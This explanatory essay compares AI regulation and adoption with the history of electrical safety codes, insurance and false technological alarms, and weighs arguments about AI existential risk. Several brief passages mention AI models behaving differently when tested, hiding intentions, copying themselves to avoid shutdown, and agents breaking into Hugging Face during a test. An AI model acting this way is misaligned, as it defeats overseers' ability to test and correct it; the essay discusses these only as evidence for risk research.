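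A council of outside experts, chosen for having no business interest in the result, reviewed the findings. If the switch passed, a UL inspector went to the factory, because a company could make one good sample and then ship thousands of bad copies. The inspector checked the first lot against a handbook written for that product and came back regularly. The company could then put UL's label on the switches. UL started the label service in 1906 and went from issuing 50 million labels a year in 1915 to 50 million a month in 1923.

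UL also sent its results to insurers. In 1899 the National Board of Fire Underwriters had added a list of approved fittings to the code, so electricians knew what insurers would accept. Owners who followed the rules and used approved products paid less for fire insurance. Finally, an inspector checked the finished wiring. The code left many decisions to "the Inspection Department having jurisdiction", which in the early years usually meant an insurer's inspector, since few governments had their own. States and cities later based their laws on the insurers' rules.

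Even owners who had never heard of Merrill therefore had a reason to buy safe switches, and manufacturers had a reason to make them. Proposals for AI certification are meant to create similar incentives.

### The Triangle fire

Insurers cared mainly about buildings, which could leave the people inside unprotected. On March 25, 1911, a fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 workers, most of them young women. The building was fireproof and survived, and the factory's owners had insurance. But workers on the ninth floor found a stairway door locked, and the fire department's ladders did not reach them.

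New York law already banned employers from locking factory doors during working hours, but the state had too few inspectors to enforce it. After the Triangle fire, the legislature set up a commission, and new laws then required fire drills and, in many tall factories, automatic sprinklers. Sprinklers were an old invention. PASS National describes how insurers met in New York to agree on common sprinkler rules at the same time as the 1896 meeting on wiring. Many mill owners had installed sprinklers to get cheaper insurance, but the Triangle owners had not, and companies like theirs installed them only when the law required it.

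Deaths from fire have fallen a long way since then. Between 1980 and 2022 alone, annual fire deaths in the United States fell from about 6,500 to about 3,800, while the population grew by nearly half. Codes deserve part of the credit, as do smoke alarms, safer heaters, better treatment of burns and the decline of smoking. Electric light had earlier replaced many open flames. Some of these causes overlap, since building codes also require smoke alarms, so it is hard to say precisely how much of the decline is due to regulation.

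### Private rules and public rules

Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, use the same history to argue for leaving much of the work to insurers. They point out that Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurance company in Philadelphia in 1752 that encouraged people to build in brick, and say he solved the city's fire problem "not through regulation but through market incentives". They expect government rules for AI to be too broad or soon out of date, and think insurers can adapt faster. Dattani and Kvist run a company meant to use insurance this way for AI.

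The early history of UL supports them well. Insurers paid for the laboratory and published the code without waiting for Congress. But Franklin also wanted public rules. In 1735 he proposed that the mayor license chimney sweeps, and that a sweep pay a fine if a chimney caught fire within 15 days of cleaning. New York's wires went underground because the city insisted. The federal government also wrote electrical rules, in the Bureau of Standards' *National Electrical Safety Code*, which covered power stations and overhead lines.

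Trout and colleagues also say that the crash-test institute American car insurers founded in 1959 contributed to a 90 percent fall in deaths per mile driven over the 20th century. Much of that fall came before 1959, and federal safety standards and better roads account for some of the rest.

Local and informal control of steamboats failed for decades. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note, describes three American steamboat laws. The 1838 law required inspectors to make sure that boilers were safe but did not define "safe". Local judges chose the inspectors, often badly, because most people who understood boilers had money invested in them. An 1852 law added pressure tests, approved materials and licences for engineers, but still left enforcement to local officials. In 1865 the *Sultana* set off with a badly repaired boiler and more than 2,400 people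 aboard, far more than it could safely carry. The boiler exploded and over 1,700 of them died, by the note's estimate. In 1871 Congress gave a single federal service the power to inspect ships, license officers and investigate accidents. The note recommends a similarly expert and central regulator for AI.

Insurers probably did better with wiring than with steamboats or factories because they lost much more money when a badly wired building burned down than when a passenger or worker died. This suggests relying on insurers for AI harms they would have to pay for, and on governments for harms whose victims have no claim against the company or are unlikely to win one.

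The history doesn't settle how many rule-makers there should be, either. The Spectator's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) asks readers to imagine a government in 1900 setting up a Department of Electricity to write rules for everything from houses to toys, and says the job would have been impossibly complex. It blames this kind of centralisation for the slow licensing of American nuclear power plants. But the 1897 code already went some way towards a general set of rules, covering power stations, trolley lines, the wiring of buildings and even ships. The same wire can start a fire in any of these places, so it made sense to have common rules for wire and separate rules for toasters. AI companies also sell one model for thousands of uses, and regulators could test the model centrally and leave its use in hospitals to hospital regulators.

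### Certifying and insuring AI

Dattani and Kvist's company, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is the most direct attempt to copy UL. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reported its launch in July 2025. AIUC writes a safety standard, audits AI agents against it and arranges insurance for companies that sell or use them. Reinsurance News reports that the cost and availability of cover depend on the audit, so safer products get better terms. *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (TBPN Digest, 2026) describes a standard with 50 requirements and a first policy, backed by established insurers, for the voice company ElevenLabs. The policy covers data leaks and money that customers lose because an agent makes something up.

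The Institute for Law & AI lists ways insurers can change a client's behavior. They can require the client to meet a standard before they cover it, charge less for safer practices, audit or monitor the client, and refuse to pay if it breaks the terms. Fire insurers in the 1890s used much the same methods.

Fire insurers could also learn from frequent fires. An insurer that knows how often badly wired mills burn can work out how much a better switch is worth. AIUC can collect similar records for chatbots that give customers wrong information, because these errors are common and individually small, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. Trout and colleagues admit that good models of the risk from the most advanced systems are a "critical component" still missing.

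Better models would not fully solve the problem, because insurers limit how much they will pay. If an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $1 billion a year, and society should be willing to spend a lot to prevent it. But if the policy pays out at most $100 million, the insurer's expected loss is only $100,000 a year, so it has no reason to offer a larger discount than that for preventing the disaster. The AI company has little reason to ask for more cover, since it can't lose more than it owns, and if everyone dies, nobody makes a claim. Insurance could therefore make everyday AI products more reliable while doing very little about the extinction risk that the 2023 statement addresses.

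Testing is also harder for AI than for switches. Companies update their models often, and customers connect them to tools that the tester never saw. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Testing AI is easier in one respect, because every copy of a model is identical and inspectors don't have to look for a bad batch.

### AI as a public utility

Governments regulated electricity companies as well as electrical wiring. Tom's Guide's *People will buy intelligence from us on a meter* reports that Altman's remark about the meter made critics worry about who would control AI. Public-utility law of the kind Sitaraman considers for AI would give governments some of that control.

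Britain went further and put part of the industry under public control. *The Old AI* explains that British electricity cost more than American electricity in the early 1920s because many small companies ran their own stations and no grid connected them. A public board set up in 1926 built the grid and bought power from the most efficient stations first. Britain caught up with the best American practice within nine years. The government began selling off the industry in 1990, when the grid was long finished and the drawbacks of public management had become more obvious. The draft cites this as evidence that public control can make a country more competitive, and that the best form of it changes as a technology matures.

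The comparison with utility regulation is a reasonable answer to people who say that any regulation of AI will hand the lead to other countries. It has little to do with catastrophe, because utility commissions decide what customers pay, and a fairly priced model can be as dangerous as an expensive one. Utility regulation could even make some things worse. If a regulator guarantees a company a return on whatever it builds, the company has less reason to be careful about what it builds, and AI companies are already spending enormous sums on data centres.

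### Whether codes protect large companies

In 2024 the California legislature passed S.B. 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to assess the models' risks and be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Opponents said that big companies could afford to comply but start-ups could not, and that fear of lawsuits would stop developers from sharing open models. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* treats this argument as one of the two main criticisms of the bill.

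Electrical history partly supports the critics. General Electric and Westinghouse helped write the 1897 code, and a small inventor had to pay for UL's tests even if the product failed. Edison's proposals show how a company can use a safety rule against a competitor.

But small companies also suffered from having no common rules. When there were five codes, a company that wanted to sell a switch across the country had to deal with all of them. One code and one label let an unknown manufacturer show that its switch was as safe as General Electric's. Trout and colleagues see a parallel in AI. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers of its AI tools against copyright claims, and OpenAI and Adobe soon made similar promises. Smaller companies couldn't easily do that on their own, so they bought insurance that let them make comparable offers.

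The cost also depends on how strict the rules are, which worried the 1897 code's drafters. Earley quotes minutes in which one speaker warned that expensive standards would "stagnate the whole business", as he thought the Board of Trade had done in London. Edison had praised the same British system in 1889 because it gave the Board clear authority to make safety rules, while New York's officials argued over who was in charge. Both men could have been right, since a regulator with clear authority can still write bad rules.

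Lawmakers can also exempt small companies, but the exemption may let dangerous products through. S.B. 1047 applied only to models that used more than 10^26 computing operations in training and cost more than $100 million. The law review note cites a projection that training at that scale would cost about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million by 2029, so models as powerful as the ones the bill was written for would have been exempt within a few years. The electrical code avoided becoming outdated in this way through constant revision, and grew from 64 pages in 1897 to 901 in 2020.

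An earlier version of the bill also covered any model likely to perform as well as those above the computing threshold, whatever it cost to train. Legislators removed that clause under political pressure. It would have required a small company with a very capable model to meet the same requirements as a large one, much as UL gave a small manufacturer's switch the same tests as General Electric's.

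## Do past false alarms make this one less likely to be true?

New Yorkers in 1889 did not have to guess whether electric wires could kill, because they had seen it happen. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe of the kind that the 2023 signatories warned about, so some sceptics judge the warning by how earlier warnings turned out. They argue as follows:

1. People feared many earlier technologies.
2. Those fears did not come true.
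3. So the fear of AI probably won't come true either.

Sarah Guo, who founded the venture capital firm Conviction, said at the DealBook Summit that "everything from trains to electricity was considered the end of the world." James Lewis gave more examples in an article for the Washington think tank CSIS. *The New Republic* announced an age of famine in 1964, and writers in the early 1970s thought the earth, which now has 8 billion people, could not sustain 4 billion. Lewis concludes that laws based on fear of AI would stifle economies and hurt poorer people most. Fortune (2026) carried a similar argument about work, recalling a claim that truck drivers would be obsolete as soon as 2019.

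Ben Landau-Taylor makes the argument more carefully in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026). After the First World War, politicians and writers all over the West expected the next war to end civilisation. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, predicted that air power would wipe out European civilisation. Later generations feared worldwide fallout, overpopulation, exhausted mines, pollution and nuclear winter. Landau-Taylor thinks the public loses interest in a predicted apocalypse if it hasn't happened within 20 or 30 years. He still wants people to judge each prediction on its technical merits, and he doesn't infer from this history that AI is safe. Because so many incomplete arguments have found an audience, he wants people to insist on a complete one.

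People often argue from a single false alarm. Scott Alexander complained in 2024 that they kept offering him one, most recently about coffee, as if it settled the question. He compared this to arguing that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut were fish. One false alarm shows that a fear can be wrong, which everybody already knew, and it is even weaker evidence if the speaker went looking for it. Alexander admitted that his own side does something similar when it cites Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to get one. That story shows only that experts sometimes call possible things impossible.

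### Fifty false alarms

A long list of false alarms is stronger evidence against a new alarm than a single false alarm. Pierre-Simon Laplace's 18th-century rule of succession estimates that if something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it will happen in the next trial is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). If people have raised 50 alarms about technological catastrophe and no catastrophe followed, the estimated chance that one will follow the next alarm is 1/52, or about 2 percent.

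The rule never gives a probability of zero, because something that hasn't happened yet may still be possible. It assumes that before the first trial every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. A sceptic can fairly object that this assumption makes the estimate too high, since with no past cases the rule gives a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. Another standard version adds a half instead of one to the numerator and one instead of two to the denominator, and gives about 1 percent.

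But 50 false alarms can't rule out a higher figure either. If one alarm in 20 were true, a run of 50 false ones would happen about 8 percent of the time. The rule also assumes that every alarm has the same chance of being true. Landau-Taylor thinks technology's power to destroy has grown since 1918, so an estimate based on the earliest cases on his list may be too low for the latest ones.

If the chance is 2 percent, AI probably won't destroy humanity, but the risk is still too high to ignore. A regulator who thought an airliner had a 2 percent chance of crashing would ground it. With 8 billion people alive, a 2 percent chance of extinction means an average of 160 million deaths. This doesn't justify any particular law, because a law may cost a great deal and barely reduce the risk.

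In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not use such figures at all. They accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late. But they write that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasions, for example. If they are right, nobody should rely on Alexander's estimate of 33 percent or the sceptics' 2 percent.

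### How much an alarm adds

Sceptics also use the record of past false alarms to discount the alarm about AI. They are right, up to a point, that if people panic about nearly everything, their panic about AI is weak evidence that AI is dangerous.

Suppose that 2 percent of major new technologies are catastrophically dangerous, and that dangerous technologies cause alarm 90 percent of the time and harmless ones 60 percent. Out of 1,000 technologies, 20 are dangerous, and 18 of those cause alarm. The other 980 are harmless, and 588 of them also cause alarm. Of the 606 technologies that cause alarm, 18 are dangerous, or about 3 percent, so hearing the alarm should raise a person's estimate that a technology is dangerous only from 2 percent to about 3 percent.

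The alarm should not lower the estimate. Even if people panicked over every technology, the estimate would stay at 2 percent. It would fall only if harmless technologies caused alarm more often than dangerous ones. That could be true, since comic books probably frightened more parents than leaded petrol did. If 90 percent of harmless technologies caused alarm and only 60 percent of dangerous ones did, the alarm would lower the estimate to 1.3 percent. But a sceptic would need evidence that people worry more about harmless technologies, and nobody seems to have collected it.

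The answer also depends on who gives the warning. Suppose the people who build a technology warn the public about half of the dangerous ones and only 5 percent of the harmless ones. If a technology had a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, a warning from its builders would raise that to about 17 percent. These numbers are invented too, but by the same reasoning a warning from Geoffrey Hinton could count for more than one from a newspaper columnist.

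Repeated warnings from insiders add less evidence than they seem to. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives." Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. Insiders who have read the same arguments and worked at the same few companies don't form their views independently, so a listener shouldn't raise their estimate of the risk by the same factor after each warning.

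### Railway madness and the end of the world

The list of 50 also mixes very different fears. Victorian doctors speculated in medical journals that the speed and jolting of trains injured the brain and drove passengers mad, and by-laws required railways to put "insane persons" in a separate carriage. The doctors were wrong, but they feared for the passengers, and nobody seems to have argued seriously that trains or electricity would wipe out humanity. Landau-Taylor found no popular fear of a technological apocalypse before the First World War, even in the decades when trains and electric light were changing city life. Guo's sentence is therefore historically wrong, as a sceptic's research helps to show.

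Some false warnings really were about the end of the world. In 2008 a man in Hawaii went to court to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists overwhelmingly agreed that he was wrong and could explain why. People who worry about AI can't get the same reassurance, because AI researchers disagree about the risk.

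Suppose that only five past alarms were both about human extinction and serious enough to count. The rule of succession then gives 1/7, or 14 percent. This figure is higher because the rule starts from even odds and five cases contain less information than 50, not because AI is more dangerous. It is a mistake to quote either 14 percent or 2 percent as a forecast.

In *AI Reference Classes* (2023), Freitas Groff used several reference classes to estimate the starting odds of human extinction from artificial general intelligence by 2070. The results ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Most of the classes did not support odds above even. Freitas Groff also estimated a 5 to 60 percent chance that AI would control the resources humans now control, and concluded that the worry is not a "Pascal's mugging", an argument in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss overrides everything else.

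Each side can pick the class of past cases that suits it. A contributor to LessWrong dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion on the grounds that it belonged with all other beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have always failed. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* to choosing a class and then refusing to consider anything specific about the case. Past cases are a good guide when they resemble the new case about as closely as they resemble each other. For example, last year's Christmas shopping is a good guide to how long this year's will take. Alarms about famine, jazz and a runaway computer program have much less in common.

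### Checking the lists of false alarms

Some entries on the sceptics' lists are not clear failures. Lewis mocks a pundit's 2019 forecast that a pandemic would rapidly kill tens of millions of people, because COVID-19 killed 7 million in three years. But the pundit warned of a terrible pandemic months before one began, and 7 million is roughly the number of confirmed deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone.

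Lewis also makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which he considers the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe. If one of these alarms was justified, a sceptic has to give a reason, beyond the list itself, for grouping AI with the false alarms rather than with nuclear weapons.

Some predictions failed because people acted on them, so, as with Y2K, it is hard to call them false alarms. Landau-Taylor writes that most wealthy countries made industry install cleaner technology in the 1970s, which largely solved the pollution problem. In other cases, whether the alarm was false depends on which warning you judge. Landau-Taylor counts the climate apocalypse as a failed prophecy because predictions of an uninhabitable planet had no scientific basis. But the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first credible warning about carbon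 dioxide to 1897, and that warning was right.

Even the alarm about coffee may not have been false. Kings worried that coffee houses would breed revolution, and according to algon33's *The doomers were right*, they did. Machines also put textile workers out of work, as the workers had predicted. Later generations may be glad of the revolution and the cheap cloth, but that is a disagreement with the alarmists' values and doesn't make their predictions wrong.

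In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the same agency, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 health and environmental scares that various authors had called false alarms. They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later science had shown, with at least 67 percent confidence, that the risk did not exist. Only four cases qualified: a 1976 swine flu scare, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. In about a third of the 88, the danger was real, as with acid rain, and in another third the science was still unsettled.

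Those results are a good reason to distrust lists of false alarms, but they don't mean that only 4 warnings in 88 are false. Hansen and Tickner leave out alarms that governments never acted on, such as the claims that coffee causes pancreatic cancer and that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism. Sceptics have alarms like these in mind. Some unsettled cases may since have turned out harmless; research on mobile phones, for example, has become more reassuring. To find the true rate, somebody would have to sample warnings without knowing in advance how they ended.

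The swine flu case shows that a short record can also mislead people into alarm. In January 1976, 12 soldiers in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. American officials saw that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic, and that epidemics had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, so another seemed due. The government vaccinated 40 million people, some of whom died as a result, and the epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but others thought that distributing it would then take too long.

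### Nobody records an extinction

No warning of human extinction has ever come true, but if one had, nobody would be alive to record it. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) make this point about physical disasters that would destroy the planet in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* Observers always find themselves in places that have escaped destruction, so the Earth's long survival doesn't show that such disasters are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom used the ages of planets instead. If disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. From this they calculated that natural disasters of this kind strike at most once in a billion years, a limit that doesn't cover anything people might build.

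Milan Ćirković uses a toy model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) to show how large the error could be. Suppose catastrophe strikes 500 of 1,000 inhabited planets, and life intelligent enough to study history survives on only 50 of those 500. That leaves 550 planets with historians, of which 50, or 9 percent, have had a catastrophe. The true rate was 50 percent, so the historians would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. As the chance of surviving a catastrophe falls towards zero, this factor grows without limit and the historical record becomes useless for estimating the danger.

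Other philosophers, including Thomas (2024) in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the missing histories do not bias estimates in this way. The dispute is partly about whether our survival is evidence. Suppose an old invention was equally likely to have been perfectly safe or to have had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. People who count their survival as evidence should now think the invention is twice as likely to have been safe as dangerous, while those who reason that they could never have observed anything else should stay at even odds.

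Survivor selection makes little difference to most of the sceptics' examples. A famine that killed half of humanity would have left billions of people to write about it, so the absence of one is real evidence that the forecasters of famine were wrong. Survivor selection weakens only the argument from failed warnings of total extinction, and even there it doesn't show that any of the dangers was large.

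### "This time is different"

Sceptics have a good reply to sorting cases this way. Failed predictions also came with reasons why they were unlike earlier ones, and an advocate can always find some difference between AI risk and the last prediction that failed. If such differences were enough to set aside the record of past failures, that record could never count against any new prediction.

Landau-Taylor says that careful thinkers show that something could destroy civilisation in principle, and then they or their followers claim, with much weaker support, that it will happen soon. In this account, the careful ones add caveats and avoid dates, so nobody can prove them wrong. Yudkowsky refuses to give a date for superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario published in 2025, needed an added note explaining that 2027 was only its forecasters' single most likely year and that their median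 dates ran from 2028 to 2032.

One fair test is to ask why the earlier predictions failed and whether the same thing would protect people from AI. Farmers prevented the predicted famine by growing more food, and factories cut pollution by installing filters. Both harms grew slowly and visibly, so people had time to respond. To meet this test, an advocate has to name a relevant difference, not simply call AI unprecedented. For example, an advocate might argue that an advanced AI could hide its intentions until it was too late to respond, which researchers can look for in experiments.

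Few people had predicted that the AI systems already released would end the world, but the journalist Kevin Roose said the public was starting to discount the predictions of people worried about AI because systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world." When OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2 in 2019, for example, it was worried about misinformation and other misuse. Hinton said in 2023 that smarter-than-human AI might be 5 to 20 years away, so nobody can call that forecast wrong before 2043. Campaigners have been more careless about policy, and some demanded strict controls on models that now look harmless. Those demands were precautions rather than predictions, but the public may not remember the difference.

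Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, fears that premature alarms will lead people to ignore a later one that is true. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the boy's lies made the villagers stop listening, but they didn't make a wolf any less likely to come, and one eventually did.

### Evidence about AI itself

A 2023 experiment shows how much the choice of starting point matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of discussion between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" who had done extremely well in forecasting contests. The typical worried participant's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the typical sceptic's rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

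Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their disagreement. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had helped to choose the worried group, so that group may not represent everyone who fears AI.

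The two groups were mostly looking for different evidence. The worried group tended to care most about questions of alignment, while the sceptics wanted to know whether AI would seek power in harmful ways or help to create lethal technologies. But both would adjust their views depending on whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group found by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously, and the worried group would worry somewhat less if years passed without one. Economic effects and progress in many ordinary capabilities mattered much less to both groups. No single question was likely to settle the dispute, and the researchers expected the answer to one of the best to narrow the gap by only about 1 percentage point.

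Stronger evidence could change people's estimates much more. Suppose a test result is 50 times as likely if AI is catastrophically dangerous as if it is not. Someone who started at 0.1 percent should move to about 5 percent, and someone who started at 20 percent should move to about 93 percent. After a second, independent result of the same strength, they should be at about 71 and 99.8 percent. The higher estimate, which started at 200 times the lower one, would then be less than one and a half times as large. Two independent, equally strong reassuring results would instead bring the person who started at 20 percent down to about 0.01 percent.

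The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face is the kind of evidence the sceptics asked for, but it is far from decisive. It shows that AI agents can attack a real company during a test, not that they could resist a determined effort to switch them off. The most reassuring result would come from a method that reliably exposed hidden goals that researchers had planted in models, and then found none in the most capable models. A clean result is very weak evidence of safety if a deceptive model could also pass the test, because a dangerous model would be almost as likely to produce it as a safe one.

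## Is AI spreading at the pace of electricity?

It is easier to check how fast AI is spreading than whether it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would take decades to change the economy, as the electric motor did, which would give people time to adapt. Four years after ChatGPT's release, AI has reached people far faster than electricity did, but there is much less evidence that it has changed how businesses work. The two sides disagree about which of these facts matters more.

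### From launch to half the population

One way to compare how fast technologies spread is to measure from when ordinary customers could first buy them. The figures below for computers come from Census Bureau counts of American homes, and those for the internet come from Pew Research Center surveys.

| Technology | On the market | Early figure | About half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric light | About 1881 | 3% of homes in 1899 | About 1920 |
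| Personal computer | 1981 (IBM PC) | 8% of homes in 1984 | 2000 |
| Internet | 1993 (first popular web browser) | 14% of adults in 1995 | About 2000 |
| Generative AI | 2022 (ChatGPT) | 40% of adults in August 2024 | 2026 |

The electricity figure is for homes with electric light and the AI figure is for adults who have asked a chatbot a question, but that difference can't explain a gap between 40 years and four. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, about a seventh of the world's population.

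AI has spread quickly partly because it runs on things people already had. In 1899, a family that wanted electric light needed a power line in the street and an electrician to wire the house. In 1984, a home computer was expensive. Most people could use ChatGPT for free on a phone they already owned. Narayanan and Kapoor cited the cost of a computer, and the hours people spend on each technology, as reasons to distrust comparisons of adoption speed. Their critics at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, reply that people will soon spend far more time on AI, and that this will matter even if they do so only because AI is cheap.

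### Trying it and using it every day

Polls give conflicting figures for how many people have used AI. Good Morning America reported a Pew survey in which 49 percent of American adults had ever used a chatbot, up from 33 percent in 2024. But in Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026), 50 percent had used an AI service in the past week, and SSRS (2026) put weekly use at 65 percent in May, up from 52 percent in February. More people can't have used AI in the past week than have ever used it, but the pollsters worded their questions differently, so changes within one poll are better evidence of AI's spread than differences between polls.

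Frequent AI use has grown quickly. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of US adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent in August. Measuring regular use of electric light didn't require a poll, because households that had paid for wiring used it every evening.

People still spent little of their work time using AI when researchers last measured it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of work hours. Business executives surveyed in early 2026 used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, which is under 4 percent of a 40-hour week. The AI Futures Project objects that hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. Hours are also becoming a worse measure, because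 a person can now spend two minutes giving an AI agent a task and leave it to work all night.

### The falling price

The most striking evidence for speed is the fall in price. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises a study by the research group Epoch AI. For five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, the researchers looked up the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates. In early 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

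Across the tests, the price of reaching a given score fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye say this is 54 times faster than the price of electricity fell. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, says the electricity figure covers 1892 to 1973. If the factor of 54 compares proportional rates, electricity got about 4.6 percent cheaper each year, and AI now gets as much cheaper in 18 months as electricity did in those 81 years.

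The exact rate at which AI prices fall is uncertain. The price of reaching a given score falls about 75-fold a year when that score first becomes possible, slowing to about fivefold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year. But even a fivefold annual fall would be more than 30 times the rate for electricity.

The price of AI is a less clear guide to its adoption. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. One reader commented that businesses also pay for retries, checking and the person who signs off on the result, and that this "price of trust" has probably fallen much more slowly. Another, Nils Lehr, pointed out that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the low price may be a subsidy. Even when electricity became cheaper, factory owners still had to pay to rebuild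 around electric motors.

### What businesses report

The best official record of adoption is a Census Bureau survey that goes to 200,000 American businesses every two weeks. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7 percent of them were using AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and about 10 percent in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and this broader question raised the figure to about 18 percent. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows a further increase since then, from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early autumn 2026.

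AI use is more common at large companies. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts the same survey by company size and finds that 40.7 percent of companies with at least 250 employees were using AI in October 2026. He made the chart because an investment firm's version from September 2025 had appeared to show adoption slowing. A year later, adoption was rising steadily at companies of every size, so a few months of flat figures are weak evidence for either side.

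If use keeps rising at the past year's pace, half of American businesses will be using AI by about the end of 2029, roughly six years after the figure was 5 percent. Electric motors took about two decades to go from 5 to 50 percent of the mechanical power in factories. This comparison favors AI, though, because the Census Bureau counts any business that has used AI even once in two weeks, while a factory with one small motor and a large steam engine added little to electricity's share of power.

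Businesses report that AI has had very little effect on their employment so far. The Bureau has asked twice whether AI had changed a business's total employment in the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 94.6 percent reported no change. Two years later, when many more businesses were using AI, 95.7 percent reported no change.

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69 percent used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected productivity or employment there over the past three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year. David estimated that electric motors added around 2.5 points a year to productivity growth in American manufacturing in the 1920s.

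These answers fit the slow view well, but they don't rule out the fast one, because executives surveyed just before a boom would also report no effect. The survey ended before near-daily use doubled, and the executives' forecast for the next three years is a guess about tools that don't exist yet.

### More code, fewer releases

Software should be one of the first industries that AI transforms, because a software company has no building to demolish and rarely needs a regulator's permission to release an app. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40 percent. The cumulative gain reached 140 percent with agents that a programmer directs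 step by step, and 180 percent with agents that work on their own.

Much of that gain never reached customers. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the developers started 50 percent more projects but made only 30 percent more releases. More apps reached the app stores, but downloads and reviews did not rise to match.

A gap of this size can arise when AI speeds up only the writing of code. Suppose writing code takes 36 percent of the time needed for a release, and testing, review and decisions take the other 64 percent. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast (a gain of 180 percent), that step falls from 36 to about 13 percent of the original time. The whole release then takes 77 percent as long as before, so the team can make 30 percent more releases. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the team could make only 56 percent more, unless the other steps also got faster.

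Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that code review is one of these slow steps. They examined 300 million work events at 718 firms, using differences in when the firms adopted AI. Coding agents shifted work from writing code to checking it. After firms adopted them, reviews of new code took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of it for changes.

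This looks like the factory that bought an electric motor and kept its overhead shafts, except that the factory gained almost nothing, while 30 percent more releases within a few years is a large gain. Counts of app releases also leave out software that companies write for their own use, and new apps may get few downloads simply because people have limited time to spend on their phones. Demirer and his co-authors expect better AI to clear some of the bottlenecks. If it does, the gain would grow beyond 30 percent.

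### A technology that can help with its own adoption

The main reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did is that AI can help people adopt it. It can plan a reorganisation, write the software that connects it to a company's records and train the staff, whereas an electric motor couldn't help a factory owner decide where to put the machines. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025) argues that AI is so general and so similar to a human assistant that people can fit it into their work with almost no preparation, as a lawyer would consult a paralegal.

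The essay argues that the boldest adopters will set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious ones. Hospitals had been slow to buy AI systems that predict sepsis, but 76 percent of doctors in one study were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. In another study, use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. When commentators suspected that the US government had used a chatbot to set its 2025 tariffs, the government denied it but would not say who had done the calculation.

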